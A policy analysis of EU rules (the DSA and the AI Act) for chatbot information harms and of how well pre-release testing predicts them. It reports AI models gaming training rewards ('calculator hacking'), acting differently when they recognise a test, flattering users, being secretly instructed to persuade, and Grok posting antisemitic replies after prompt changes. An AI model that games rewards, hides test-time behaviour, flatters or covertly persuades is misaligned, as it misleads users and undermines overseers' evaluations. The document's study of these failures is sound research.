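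The Chinese standard has much of the precision that critics say the DSA lacks. It includes a test for excessive refusals, which European rules could usefully copy. But precise thresholds don't protect political speech if the government decides which answers are acceptable. A chatbot could meet every target by answering questions about Chinese history with the official account. Clearer indicators would therefore address the objection about vagueness but not the political one, and they might make censorship more efficient.

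Some parts of the Chinese system would work much the same under any government. A hidden mark identifies a synthetic video, and a record links a wrong answer to a model version, whether or not the courts are independent. Other parts depend heavily on who is in charge. If officials can keep a service off the market, a company needs a judge who might overrule them. If providers must report illegal content, users need a definition of illegality that doesn't include criticism of the government. Outside researchers need to be free to publish embarrassing findings without fear of punishment.

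Chinese companies and users have little protection of this sort, because the internet regulator is also an arm of the Communist Party and the courts accept the party's leadership. The EU has independent courts, an elected parliament and a free press, so joining the two stages there wouldn't produce the Chinese system. But the comparison supports the distinction Barata and Calvet-Bademunt draw between the Commission, a political body, and the independent authorities that enforce the DSA at national level. Independence matters more as a government gives a single supervisor of both stages more power.

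### The First Amendment and American pressure

In the United States, the First Amendment prevents the government from banning most speech just because it is false. California passed two laws that tested this limit in 2024, after Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign video in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her own candidacy. One law banned knowingly distributing deceptive election content, including deepfakes of candidates, in the months around a vote, and the other required large platforms to remove or label such content. Kohls sued, and X and the satirical site The Babylon Bee joined the litigation.

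In October 2024, federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law while the case continued. The law allowed parody if it carried a label at least as large as the biggest text in the video, but on Kohls's video such a label would have filled the screen. Mendez thought the state had less restrictive options, such as answering false speech with more speech. He struck the law down in August 2025 on First Amendment grounds. The second law failed that month under Section 230, a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

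A duty to reduce harm to civic discourse would probably face both obstacles. Narrower rules have better prospects. The Supreme Court indicated in 2018 that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Such a ban would cover a campaign that deliberately advertises the wrong polling date, but not a chatbot that gives the wrong date by mistake. In 2025, Congress required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Critics of systemic-risk rules want the law to address specific illegal acts like these, but rules this narrow do little about the most common information harm, an unintentional error repeated to thousands of voters.

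American officials have also put direct pressure on the EU. In December 2025, the State Department announced visa bans on Breton and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. The US government has since said it will join Musk's attempt to overturn the fine on X, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. Tech Policy Press links this criticism to the repeated assurances in the EU's overview of systemic risks that the DSA doesn't threaten free speech. If the Commission dropped a well-founded case to avoid a trade dispute, it would confirm the critics' view that a political body judges these risks poorly, although the result would be too little enforcement instead of too much.

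## Can tests before release predict information harms?

The four positions first disagree about how much a developer can learn before the public uses its product. If a chatbot's developer runs 30,000 independent test conversations and a particular fault never appears, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the fault's true rate is below about 1 in 10,000. A fault that rare could still produce many faulty answers in a widely used product. ChatGPT's search function had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to 30 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. If each of them asked ten questions a month, a fault at a rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 185,600 faulty answers every month.

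The calculation relies on a statistical rule of thumb. If a fault has probability p, then n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which is 1 in 10,000 for 30,000 tests. To lower the ceiling to 1,000 faulty answers a month, the developer would need about 5.6 million tests with no faults.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. A developer who asks 300 questions 100 times each also has 30,000 conversations, but learns little about any other questions. For a fault that only certain questions trigger, the ceiling is closer to 3 in 300, or 1 percent. The grader must also recognise the fault. A grader who doesn't know that Arizona moved its primary will mark the old date as correct.

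Common faults are much easier to find. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, 12 percent of the English answers to ordinary voters could have misled them badly. A test of 50 independent questions would have about one chance in 600 of missing a fault that common. A developer can therefore find many false election answers before release with a modest test, as long as someone thinks to ask about elections.

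### Forecasting rare behaviour

Some researchers have tried to use small tests to forecast rare harmful answers. A model's answers vary, so a question that gets a harmless answer on the first attempt may get a harmful one on the thousandth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability p of a harmful answer to each question. They converted p into a score, −log(−log p), and found that the highest scores rise in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. Extending the line gives a forecast for a much larger set of questions.

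In an invented example, the riskiest question in 100 gets a harmful answer 0.1 percent of the time, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so 1 percent of the time. The line then predicts about 5 percent for the riskiest question in 10,000 and 13 percent for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer who had asked each question only once would probably have seen no harmful answers.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86 percent of cases. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a problem, but if the forecast is 1,000 harmful answers, the true number could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) mentions several newer methods for estimating rare behaviour.

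The method also assumes that test questions come from the same mix as real ones, which is often untrue. Developers choose many test prompts because they are difficult or dangerous, so the failure rate on those prompts does not reliably predict the rate in ordinary use. The prompts may also leave out entire kinds of use, and models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) give these reasons for trying another approach at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

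Researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then wrote the next reply. An automated grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, including sexual content and deceiving the user about the use of tools. After the new model's release, they repeated the count on real conversations to check the prediction from the first count. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

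When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. In the categories where the researchers could compare the two methods, the simulation was right 92 percent of the time and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts was right 54 percent of the time. The simulation forecast exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many of the rates had barely changed.

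The researchers badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", a way of gaming its training rewards. They expected it in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, especially in how tools behaved, and think engineers could reduce them. The researchers also set a threshold of about 0.003 percent for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour. With 185.6 million users each asking ten questions a month, a fault just below that threshold would still appear about 55,000 times a month.

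This is the best evidence that tests before release can predict behaviour in use. It also supports combining the two kinds of rule, because the forecast depends on records of how people used the previous product. A company that adds a chatbot to a video platform for the first time has no such records, and a sample of conversations from March will contain few questions about a November election. Public collections of conversations also gave useful, though weaker, forecasts, so outside testers could use the method without a company's private data.

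### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users, a fault the company calls "sycophancy". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A chatbot that agrees with whatever its user believes can cause information harms too, for example by confirming a false rumour about a candidate.

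OpenAI had measured the update's performance in mathematics, coding and chat, checked for harms that a malicious user might cause, and tested it with questions about suicide and health. It also measured invented facts and deception, but mostly to track progress, not to decide whether to stop a release. A small group of users then tried the new version and seemed to like it.

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy specifically. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but the company released it because the other results were good.

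The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that the behaviour was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday, it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a few days of exposure affected many people.

A larger sample would not have helped much, since the fault was common enough for ordinary users to notice over a weekend. OpenAI needed a test for that fault, and it has since added one. Supporters of stricter control before release can fairly point out that the company ignored a warning from its own testers.

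The episode also counts against relying mainly on users' reactions. OpenAI believes one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial with real users then gave the same misleading impression, because people enjoyed the flattery. Monitoring after release would also have missed the problem if it had counted only satisfied users.

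### Grok's instructions in May and July 2025

Grok went wrong twice in 2025 after changes to its "system prompt", the standing instructions that users normally don't see. In May, it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, including ones about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*).

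xAI said that someone had changed the instructions without authorisation to make Grok give a specific answer on a political topic. The person had got around the company's review process, according to the statement that VentureBeat quoted. xAI promised to stop employees from changing the instructions without review, to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock, and to publish the instructions so that the public could comment on every change.

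Grok failed again two months later. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI changed Grok's published instructions, telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, according to PolitiFact. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies on X and praised Hitler.

xAI blamed a different change. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), it said that an update on the night of 7 July had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. Among other things, these told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to keep the reply engaging. When a thread already contained hate speech, Grok therefore joined in. The instructions were active for 16 hours before xAI took the chatbot offline. The company found the lines responsible by experimenting with the instructions,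 and then simulated the threads that had set off the bad replies to check that its repair worked.

Those simulations suggest that a test could have caught the July fault if xAI had run it after the update. A test of the model alone would probably have missed it, because the fault occurred only when the model had both the old instructions and hostile posts from X. Publishing the instructions didn't help much. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that the published versions had never included a line xAI blamed, about not being afraid to offend "politically correct" people.

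After the July incident, American lawmakers asked xAI in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) what tests it completes before releasing an update, and whether it had followed a different process in May. Even a strict duty to test planned updates would have gaps. In May, an employee bypassed the review, and in July, the company did not know that it was restoring the old instructions. Only a check on the running product reliably catches unintended changes.

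### Persuasion in a single conversation

Testing how well a model persuades people is harder than testing whether it gives the right polling date, because the tester has to measure the effect on a person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with increasingly skilled human persuaders in four experiments, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

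The AI models moved opinion by roughly 13 points compared with the control group. No group of humans moved it as much, even though the researchers offered the best persuaders bonuses of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
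| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead seems to come from the amount of information it gives. An AI reply averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI's replies as short and slow as a debater's, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the change in opinion very well, and participants were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. A developer who tests only for accuracy would therefore miss much of a model's power to persuade.

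In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Participants who talked with AI gave an average of 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who talked with a professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect, as had both effects on donations.

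A developer could run a similar experiment before release to compare a new model with an old one. This would directly measure how persuasive the model can be, which is more useful than asking experts for their impressions. But participants in the original experiments were paid to talk, for a median of 14 minutes, with a model that the researchers had told to persuade them. Such experiments can't show how often people have these conversations in ordinary life, or whether repeated ones would add up to a larger effect.

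### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez and colleagues tested persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot with web search and voice features and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, when people had grown used to the chatbot, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was supposed to bring up the subject at most once per conversation, and only when there was a natural opening. The other two groups used a normal chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

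| Treatment | Change in opinion (standard deviations) | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and here 0.36 of one was about half a point on a five-point scale. The open conversation had roughly ten times the effect of the covert campaign. One percentage point could still matter in a close election, since it would be 100,000 votes among ten million voters. But the margin of error for that figure runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7, so the true effect on votes could be zero.

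After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers added suggested topics and an economic news story to the product for everyone, but 40 percent of the group still never encountered the chatbot's argument. When the chatbot raised the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

More exposure did not clearly increase the effect. People whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings to persuade them received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but their views did not change more. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time. Participants also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although both groups used it about equally during the experiment.

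A developer who had relied on a paid conversation would have expected a far larger effect than the covert campaign produced, so tests can exaggerate a harm as well as miss one. Velez and colleagues conclude that future tests should measure both how often users encounter persuasive material in ordinary use and how much it persuades them.

The experiment lasted 12 weeks, including the introductory period, while the Code of Practice generally gives testers at least 20 business days. A test of 20 business days would have ended before most people had met the argument even once. It would also miss a covert instruction that a company added later, as happened with Grok in May. Outsiders could look for such an instruction by asking the same questions repeatedly and comparing the answers.

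The effect could be smaller or larger in other settings. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which they expected opinions to be easy to move, and they would expect less persuasion on a more polarised one. But a company could train a model specifically to persuade, or make it draw on biased sources, and either might work better than a restrained instruction. The participants also knew they were in a study. The experiment is good evidence that a few hidden lines of instruction can't easily change a nation's opinions, but it doesn't show what years of daily use might do.

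### Which harms tests can find

Testers can find a harm before release if it appears in the product's output and they know what to look for. If the harm also depends on later events or on how people use the product, they can find only part of it. If the harm is a change in public behaviour, even a perfect record of test answers won't show it.

| Information harm | Can testers find it before release? | Reason |
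|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to standard voting questions | Yes | Officials publish the correct answers, and the errors are often common enough for a small test to find |
| Worse answers in one language than in another | Yes | Testers can ask the same questions in both |
| Intimate images that a tool readily makes on request | Yes | Testers can request prohibited images of consenting adults and see whether the tool refuses |
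| Rare faults | In part | A clean test sets a ceiling on the rate, but a low rate can still affect many people |
| Answers that become outdated | In part | Testers can check whether a chatbot looks up current rules, but can't know next month's changes |
| Flattery that confirms false beliefs | In part | Testers can score individual replies, but its effect on a person may take months |
| Harm from changed instructions | In part | Testers can repeat their tests after planned changes, but not after changes nobody reports |
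| Persuasion and manipulation | In part | An experiment can measure the strength of an argument, but its reach depends on ordinary use |
| Deception by a fabricated video or cloned voice | In part | Testers can see what a tool will make, but not who will share it or how many people will believe it |
| News publishers' loss of readers | Only across a population | It depends on what millions of people stop clicking on |
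| Lower turnout because of false answers | Only across a population | Researchers must compare many voters to separate the effect from other reasons for not voting |
| Loss of trust in shared sources of fact | Only across a population | It develops slowly, has many causes and also affects people who don't use AI |

Some harms can move up the table as developers learn to detect them earlier. OpenAI had no release test for flattery before April 2025, when a weekend of public use gave it a reason to add one. A company could also estimate the loss of news readers early by releasing search summaries in a few regions first and comparing visits to news sites there with visits elsewhere.

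## What each EU law covers and who supervises the overlap

The DSA's duty to assess effects on media pluralism gives Google a legal reason to make such a comparison. A start-up whose search chatbot has two million users has no such duty under either the DSA or the AI Act.

Neither law would be enough by itself. With only the AI Act, the EU could make the developer of a powerful model test for harmful manipulation, but it would have little power over wrong answers about elections and none over how a platform ranks posts. With only the DSA, it could supervise wrong answers in a large search engine, but a developer could publish the weights of a dangerous model without assessing it first. These gaps come mostly from how each law identifies systemic risk.

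### Capabilities and user numbers

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must meet three conditions. It must be specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", from the model into products built on it.

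The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, or about 116 days on a computer that performs a billion billion operations a second. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as a systemic risk if its abilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Hacker and colleagues argue that powerful abilities alone shouldn't be enough for this classification, because it would then cover a leading model with near-perfect safeguards. On their reading, the model must also pose a risk that meets the three conditions.

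The DSA lists four categories of systemic risk that every very large service must assess, but it gives no single definition of the term. These duties don't depend on how advanced the technology is. A very large search engine that answers voters' questions with an old, cheap model has the same duties as one that uses the best model available.

Hacker and colleagues think the DSA has a better way of classifying systemic risk than the AI Act, because a platform doesn't lose its DSA designation when a rival releases newer software. The AI Act compares each model with the most advanced ones, so a model could stop being classed as a systemic risk when competitors release something better, even if just as many people use it and it makes the same mistakes.

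If the AI Act's reference to the EU "market" means only commerce, the Act hardly covers the harm to a voter who misses a deadline because of a chatbot, since the voter loses a vote but no money. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader reading in which fundamental rights are part of the market's legal framework, and they want the legislature to drop the reference to the market eventually. The DSA has no such condition, although both laws rest on the same treaty article about the internal market.

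### Three readings of "specific"

Whether the AI Act's systemic-risk rules cover most information harms depends on the meaning of "specific", and Hacker and colleagues set out three ways to read it.

The narrowest reading covers a category of risk, such as disinformation or cyberattacks, only if it exists exclusively in the most advanced models. Older models can also write propaganda, so this reading would exclude many of the risks that worried the legislature.

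A more moderate reading compares how much risk old and new models pose, where risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. If an older model might give a would-be terrorist slight help with a biological weapon and a newer one might give a great deal, the risk counts even though it isn't new in kind. The risk doesn't count if the old and new models are about equally dangerous, however great the danger.

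On the broadest reading, a risk can be systemic if the most advanced models have the ability that creates it, even if other models have it too. Writing fluent text would qualify as such an ability, so false answers and large-scale discrimination could both be systemic risks.

Hacker and colleagues would like a more open definition but conclude that the comparison of risk levels prevails. This comparison fits the Act's general definition of risk and a recital stating that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. The AI Office's guidelines also imply that high-impact capabilities are something more than ordinary text or image generation. Using benchmarks and training computation to identify these capabilities would make little sense if every chatbot had them.

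This reading makes it harder to treat false answers as a systemic risk, because better models tend to give fewer of them. Hacker and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3.5 invented material 40 percent of the time and its successor, GPT-4, 29 percent. At those rates, each GPT-4 error would have to do about 1.4 times as much harm as a GPT-3.5 error for the overall risk to be equal, and the Act requires it to be significantly higher. A newer model's errors could be that much more harmful, since it may write more convincingly and attach sources that look right but mislead. The researchers call this "a narrow road" to recognising false answers as a systemic risk.

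The scope for treating false answers as a systemic risk may be somewhat wider than they suggest. They accept large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk partly because people use the most advanced models for so many purposes, even though the evidence on whether larger models are more biased is mixed. The same reasoning could apply to false answers. A model with half its predecessor's error rate that answers ten times as many questions gives five times as many wrong answers. But the developer is the first to judge which risks are systemic, and one that prefers not to assess election errors has a respectable legal argument for leaving them out.

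The Act's rules for high-risk systems also require providers to manage false answers, but most chatbots aren't high-risk. The DSA covers false answers about candidates and voting procedures under its election category, and false statements about individuals under fundamental rights. It does so only when the chatbot is part of a very large service.

### AI editing and collective opinion

Both laws are harder to apply to influence that involves no false statement. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) studies AI features that rewrite or explain people's posts. LinkedIn offered a rewriting feature for more than two years before dropping it.

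The researchers gave nine models human-written posts and arguments on 13 disputed topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. They told each model to improve a post or turn an argument into a post while keeping the writer's meaning. Automated classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

The edits shifted posts in consistent directions. A version of Google's Gemma 3 moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, and the other models did much the same, apart from a few shifts that could have been chance. A model's stated opinions only moderately predicted its edits. On atheism, the models expressed favourable views when asked directly but tended to push other people's posts against it, which a developer who tested only stated opinions would have missed.

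To estimate the effect on a whole society, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard mathematical model of how opinions spread. In the model, a person's next opinion is λ × (original opinion) + (1 − λ) × (average opinion in the posts they read from people they follow), where λ is the weight on the original opinion. Before people read the posts, the AI shifts the opinion in each one part of the way towards the AI's own position.

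In the simplest version, everyone uses the AI, everyone is equally stubborn, and friends influence each other equally. The long-run change in average opinion then equals the bias from one round of editing multiplied by (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)), where m is the weight that an edit leaves on the writer's own position.

In an invented example, average opinion starts at 0.50 and the AI's position is 0.80. If each edit moves a post a tenth of the way toward the AI's position, m is 0.9 and one round of editing shifts the average post by 0.03. The network amplifies this bias only if people are fairly easy to sway. When they give their original opinions a weight of 0.1, the multiplier is about 4.7 and average opinion settles at 0.64. When that weight is 0.5, the multiplier is about 0.9 and average opinion settles at 0.53.

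The researchers also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, with edits based on Gemma's measured behaviour. When 60 percent of users let the AI edit their posts about abortion, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. It was greatest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

Nobody has measured such a shift on a real platform. The simulations assume that people who use the feature accept its edits every time, and the largest effects require people who change their minds readily. Covert arguments barely moved opinion in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, which is a reason to doubt that people are so easily persuaded. But that experiment measured a chatbot's effect on its own users, not on the friends who read their posts, so it doesn't rule out the network effect.

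Tsirtsis and colleagues then audited a live feature, the "Explain this post" button on X, which has Grok add context to a post. Following X's published instructions, they had Grok explain 78 posts about abortion, half from each side, five times each. When a post supported abortion rights, 35 percent of Grok's claims backed the post and 10 percent opposed it. When a post opposed abortion, most of the claims backed the post and only 4 percent opposed it.

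The researchers traced the difference by removing X's guidelines one at a time. Without the instruction to give "truthful and based insights" and challenge mainstream narratives, the bias was no longer statistically significant. The posts date from 2016 and concern one topic, so the audit can't measure Grok's general politics. But it is good evidence that a platform can bias its explanations with a single instruction, and that a test of the model alone would not reveal this.

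Tsirtsis and colleagues believe none of this clearly breaks EU law. The AI Act requires developers to document their tests, but it is unclear whether they have to test for slanted editing. A writing aid isn't intended to influence votes, so it falls outside the Act's high-risk category. The duty to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest would rarely apply to the platform itself. The researchers also doubt that judges would treat biased edits as a systemic risk under the DSA, partly because the edits aren't false or misleading.

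They are probably too pessimistic about the DSA. Its duty to assess negative effects on civic discourse covers lawful information, even when none of it is false. A very large platform would struggle to explain why a button that rewrites millions of political posts needed no assessment. It would be harder to prove that the platform had broken its duty to reduce the risk, because that requires some evidence of an effect on public opinion. Neither duty would apply to the same button in a small writing app.

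### ChatGPT as a search engine

ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot in the DSA's top tier (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). Its designation on 31 August 2026 rests on OpenAI's own count of 159.1 million monthly search users (PPC Land, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*), more than three times the threshold. The figure was 120.4 million in October 2025 (Agence Europe, *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*).

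*ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, gives the legal definition of a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject and returns results in any format. ChatGPT fits this definition when it searches the web, but less well when it answers from what its model learned in training. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* addresses this by calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

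The Commission could instead have classified ChatGPT as a platform. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) explains why OpenAI might have liked that. The law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users upload, so the label would have implied that a chatbot's answers are somebody else's content. Classifying ChatGPT as a search engine avoids that implication but leaves it unclear how the law treats ordinary conversation.

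Stan illustrates the doubt with an example from Politico's reporting. The DSA should now apply when a voter asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply when he talks with it about whom to vote for. A voter may do both in one conversation, asking for the candidates, receiving a list with links, and then asking which of them would bring down his rent. ChatGPT might answer from the pages it has just found, from its training or from both, and he would have no easy way to tell.

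Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the designation doesn't seem to divide ChatGPT by function. That alone doesn't settle whether it covers the chat function, because the European Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging service. But Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess the risks of its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as one of these. The Commission said it would gain powers to examine the functions behind the service and any related system "where applicable", which leaves the question open. MLex, a regulatory news service, reports that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked whether search and chat are one service or two, and whether dividing them would leave gaps.

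For election answers, the broad view is more convincing. The same model may write the answer whether or not it searches, so OpenAI can hardly assess the search function without examining the model. The narrow view would matter more for harms that can build up in conversation without any search, such as months of flattery that confirm a user's false beliefs.

The European Commission says OpenAI's compliance deadline is January 2027. Among early reports, MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gave the end of November, and PPC Land gave the end of December.

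Besides the yearly risk assessment and audit, the new duties include data access for approved researchers, twice-yearly reports on content moderation and a public archive of advertisements (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). The archive is timely because OpenAI had announced advertising in ChatGPT across Europe only weeks before the designation. Users must also have at least one recommendation option that doesn't rely on profiling, though it isn't obvious what that means for a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations. Olaizola Rosenblat describes the general difficulty as applying fixed legal definitions to services that have changed considerably since the legislature wrote those definitions.

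Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI's assessment should also cover how ChatGPT selects and cites sources, because this affects which news publishers people see. If the Commission agrees, OpenAI will have the same reason as Google to measure how many readers the publishers lose.

### Four services compared

The two laws cover a chatbot very differently depending on its size, where people use it and who developed the model.

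| Service | AI Act duties | DSA duties for very large services | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Model duties, including systemic-risk duties for the most capable models; disclosure, marking and the ban on intimate-image tools | From January 2027 for search; disputed for plain chat | The AI Office for the AI Act; the Commission's DSA staff, with Ireland's media regulator |
| A chatbot inside a very large platform | Disclosure, marking and the ban for the chatbot; model duties for whoever developed the model | Yes, as part of the platform's assessment | The AI Office for the AI Act; the Commission's DSA staff, with a national regulator |
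| A small standalone chatbot built on another firm's model | Disclosure, marking and the ban for the chatbot; model duties for the other firm | No | A national authority for the chatbot; the AI Office for the model |
| An open-weight model on a private computer | Model duties for the developer; none for someone who uses it only for personal purposes | No, unless someone posts the output on a very large service | The AI Office for the developer; nobody for the private use |

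Small chatbots are the clearest gap in the coverage of false answers. Their makers must tell users that they are talking to a machine, but have no general duty to check whether the chatbot gives the right polling date. A chatbot used by everyone in Sweden would still count as small, with far fewer than 45 million users, but it could do a great deal of damage to a Swedish election.

Neither law covers private use of an open-weight model, and neither could without monitoring people's computers. If someone makes a deepfake video at home and posts it on X, the DSA applies to how X handles it, but if they email it to twenty people, the victim has to rely on criminal law or a lawsuit.

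### Which procedure comes first

The AI Act and the DSA overlap most for ChatGPT and for chatbots inside very large platforms. Under recital 118 of the AI Act, these services are presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties if they comply with the DSA. The presumption fails only if significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover "emerge and are identified in such models".

The words "are identified" matter because a company that skips reciprocal risk analysis is unlikely to identify a risk that comes from combining the model with the platform. The presumption is also easier to defend for some duties than for others. A DSA assessment may cover a model's effect on elections fairly well, but it is a poor substitute for protecting the model's weights from theft. Many models built into platforms are also sold to other companies, whose products the platform's assessment won't examine.

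In recital 32 of the AI Omnibus, the European Union added a preference for starting with the DSA when an AI system is a very large service or part of one. The DSA's risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit are then the "first point of entry" for assessing the system. The AI Office can still investigate and punish breaches of the AI Act afterwards. The Commission's DSA staff can choose to ask the AI Office for its opinion on any earlier or parallel AI Act assessment, and on whether one of the Act's bans applies.

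Hacker and colleagues criticised the Commission's original proposal for leaving advance examination of these hybrid services entirely to the DSA team. The adopted recital is a little more balanced because it expressly allows an earlier or parallel AI Act assessment, but it still makes the DSA the normal starting point.

Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they can't remove a duty that its articles impose. The binding rule, in the amended Article 75, makes the AI Office exclusively responsible for enforcing the AI Act against the provider of any AI system that is, or is part of, a very large service. National authorities would otherwise have shared this work. The AI Office also supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same group of companies, so a firm can't change its supervisor by putting the model in one subsidiary and the chatbot in another. Exceptions cover systems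 in areas such as policing, banking and the courts, but not systems intended to influence elections.

Article 75 settles who enforces the AI Act but sets no order of procedures, so it does not oblige the AI Office to wait for a DSA assessment or audit. Under the new Article 75a, the office can demand information on its own initiative or after a complaint, order a company to explain its system, and open an investigation when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. If a national authority formally asks the office to act, the office has four months to announce that it will or give reasons for declining. A company could not credibly object to an AI Office investigation by citing the phrase "first point of entry" in a recital.

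The order may still matter a good deal in practice. An understaffed office will be tempted to leave large platforms to its DSA colleagues until something goes wrong, and it can cite the recital as a reason. The recital also refers only to AI systems. A developer's duties for the model itself, such as sending the AI Office a Model Report, have their own timetable and generally begin well before any platform adds a chatbot.

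### Sharing information and avoiding double punishment

The AI Office and the DSA staff share a Commission department but can't freely pool their files. Under recital 32, officials may use information from one law's procedures to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Article 75a sets a binding limit that makes no exception for consent, under which the AI Office may use what it collects under that article only for the purposes of the AI Act. Model Reports reach the office under the separate rules for models, so the recital's condition seems to apply to them instead.

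This limit protects companies and has some benefit for the public. A developer will probably describe a model's faults more candidly to the AI Office if its description can't be used as evidence in a DSA case. The limit also makes it harder for one office to build the detailed picture of citizens' political questions that worries critics. The drawback is that when one team knows about a fault, other teams may not learn of it.

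DSA staff can partly get around the limit. They can ask for the AI Office's opinion, although it is unclear how the office could give a useful one without drawing on what the company has told it. They can also use their own powers to demand the same test results from the company. This works well if they know what to ask for, but an official who has not heard that a model is weak in Polish has no particular reason to request its Polish test results.

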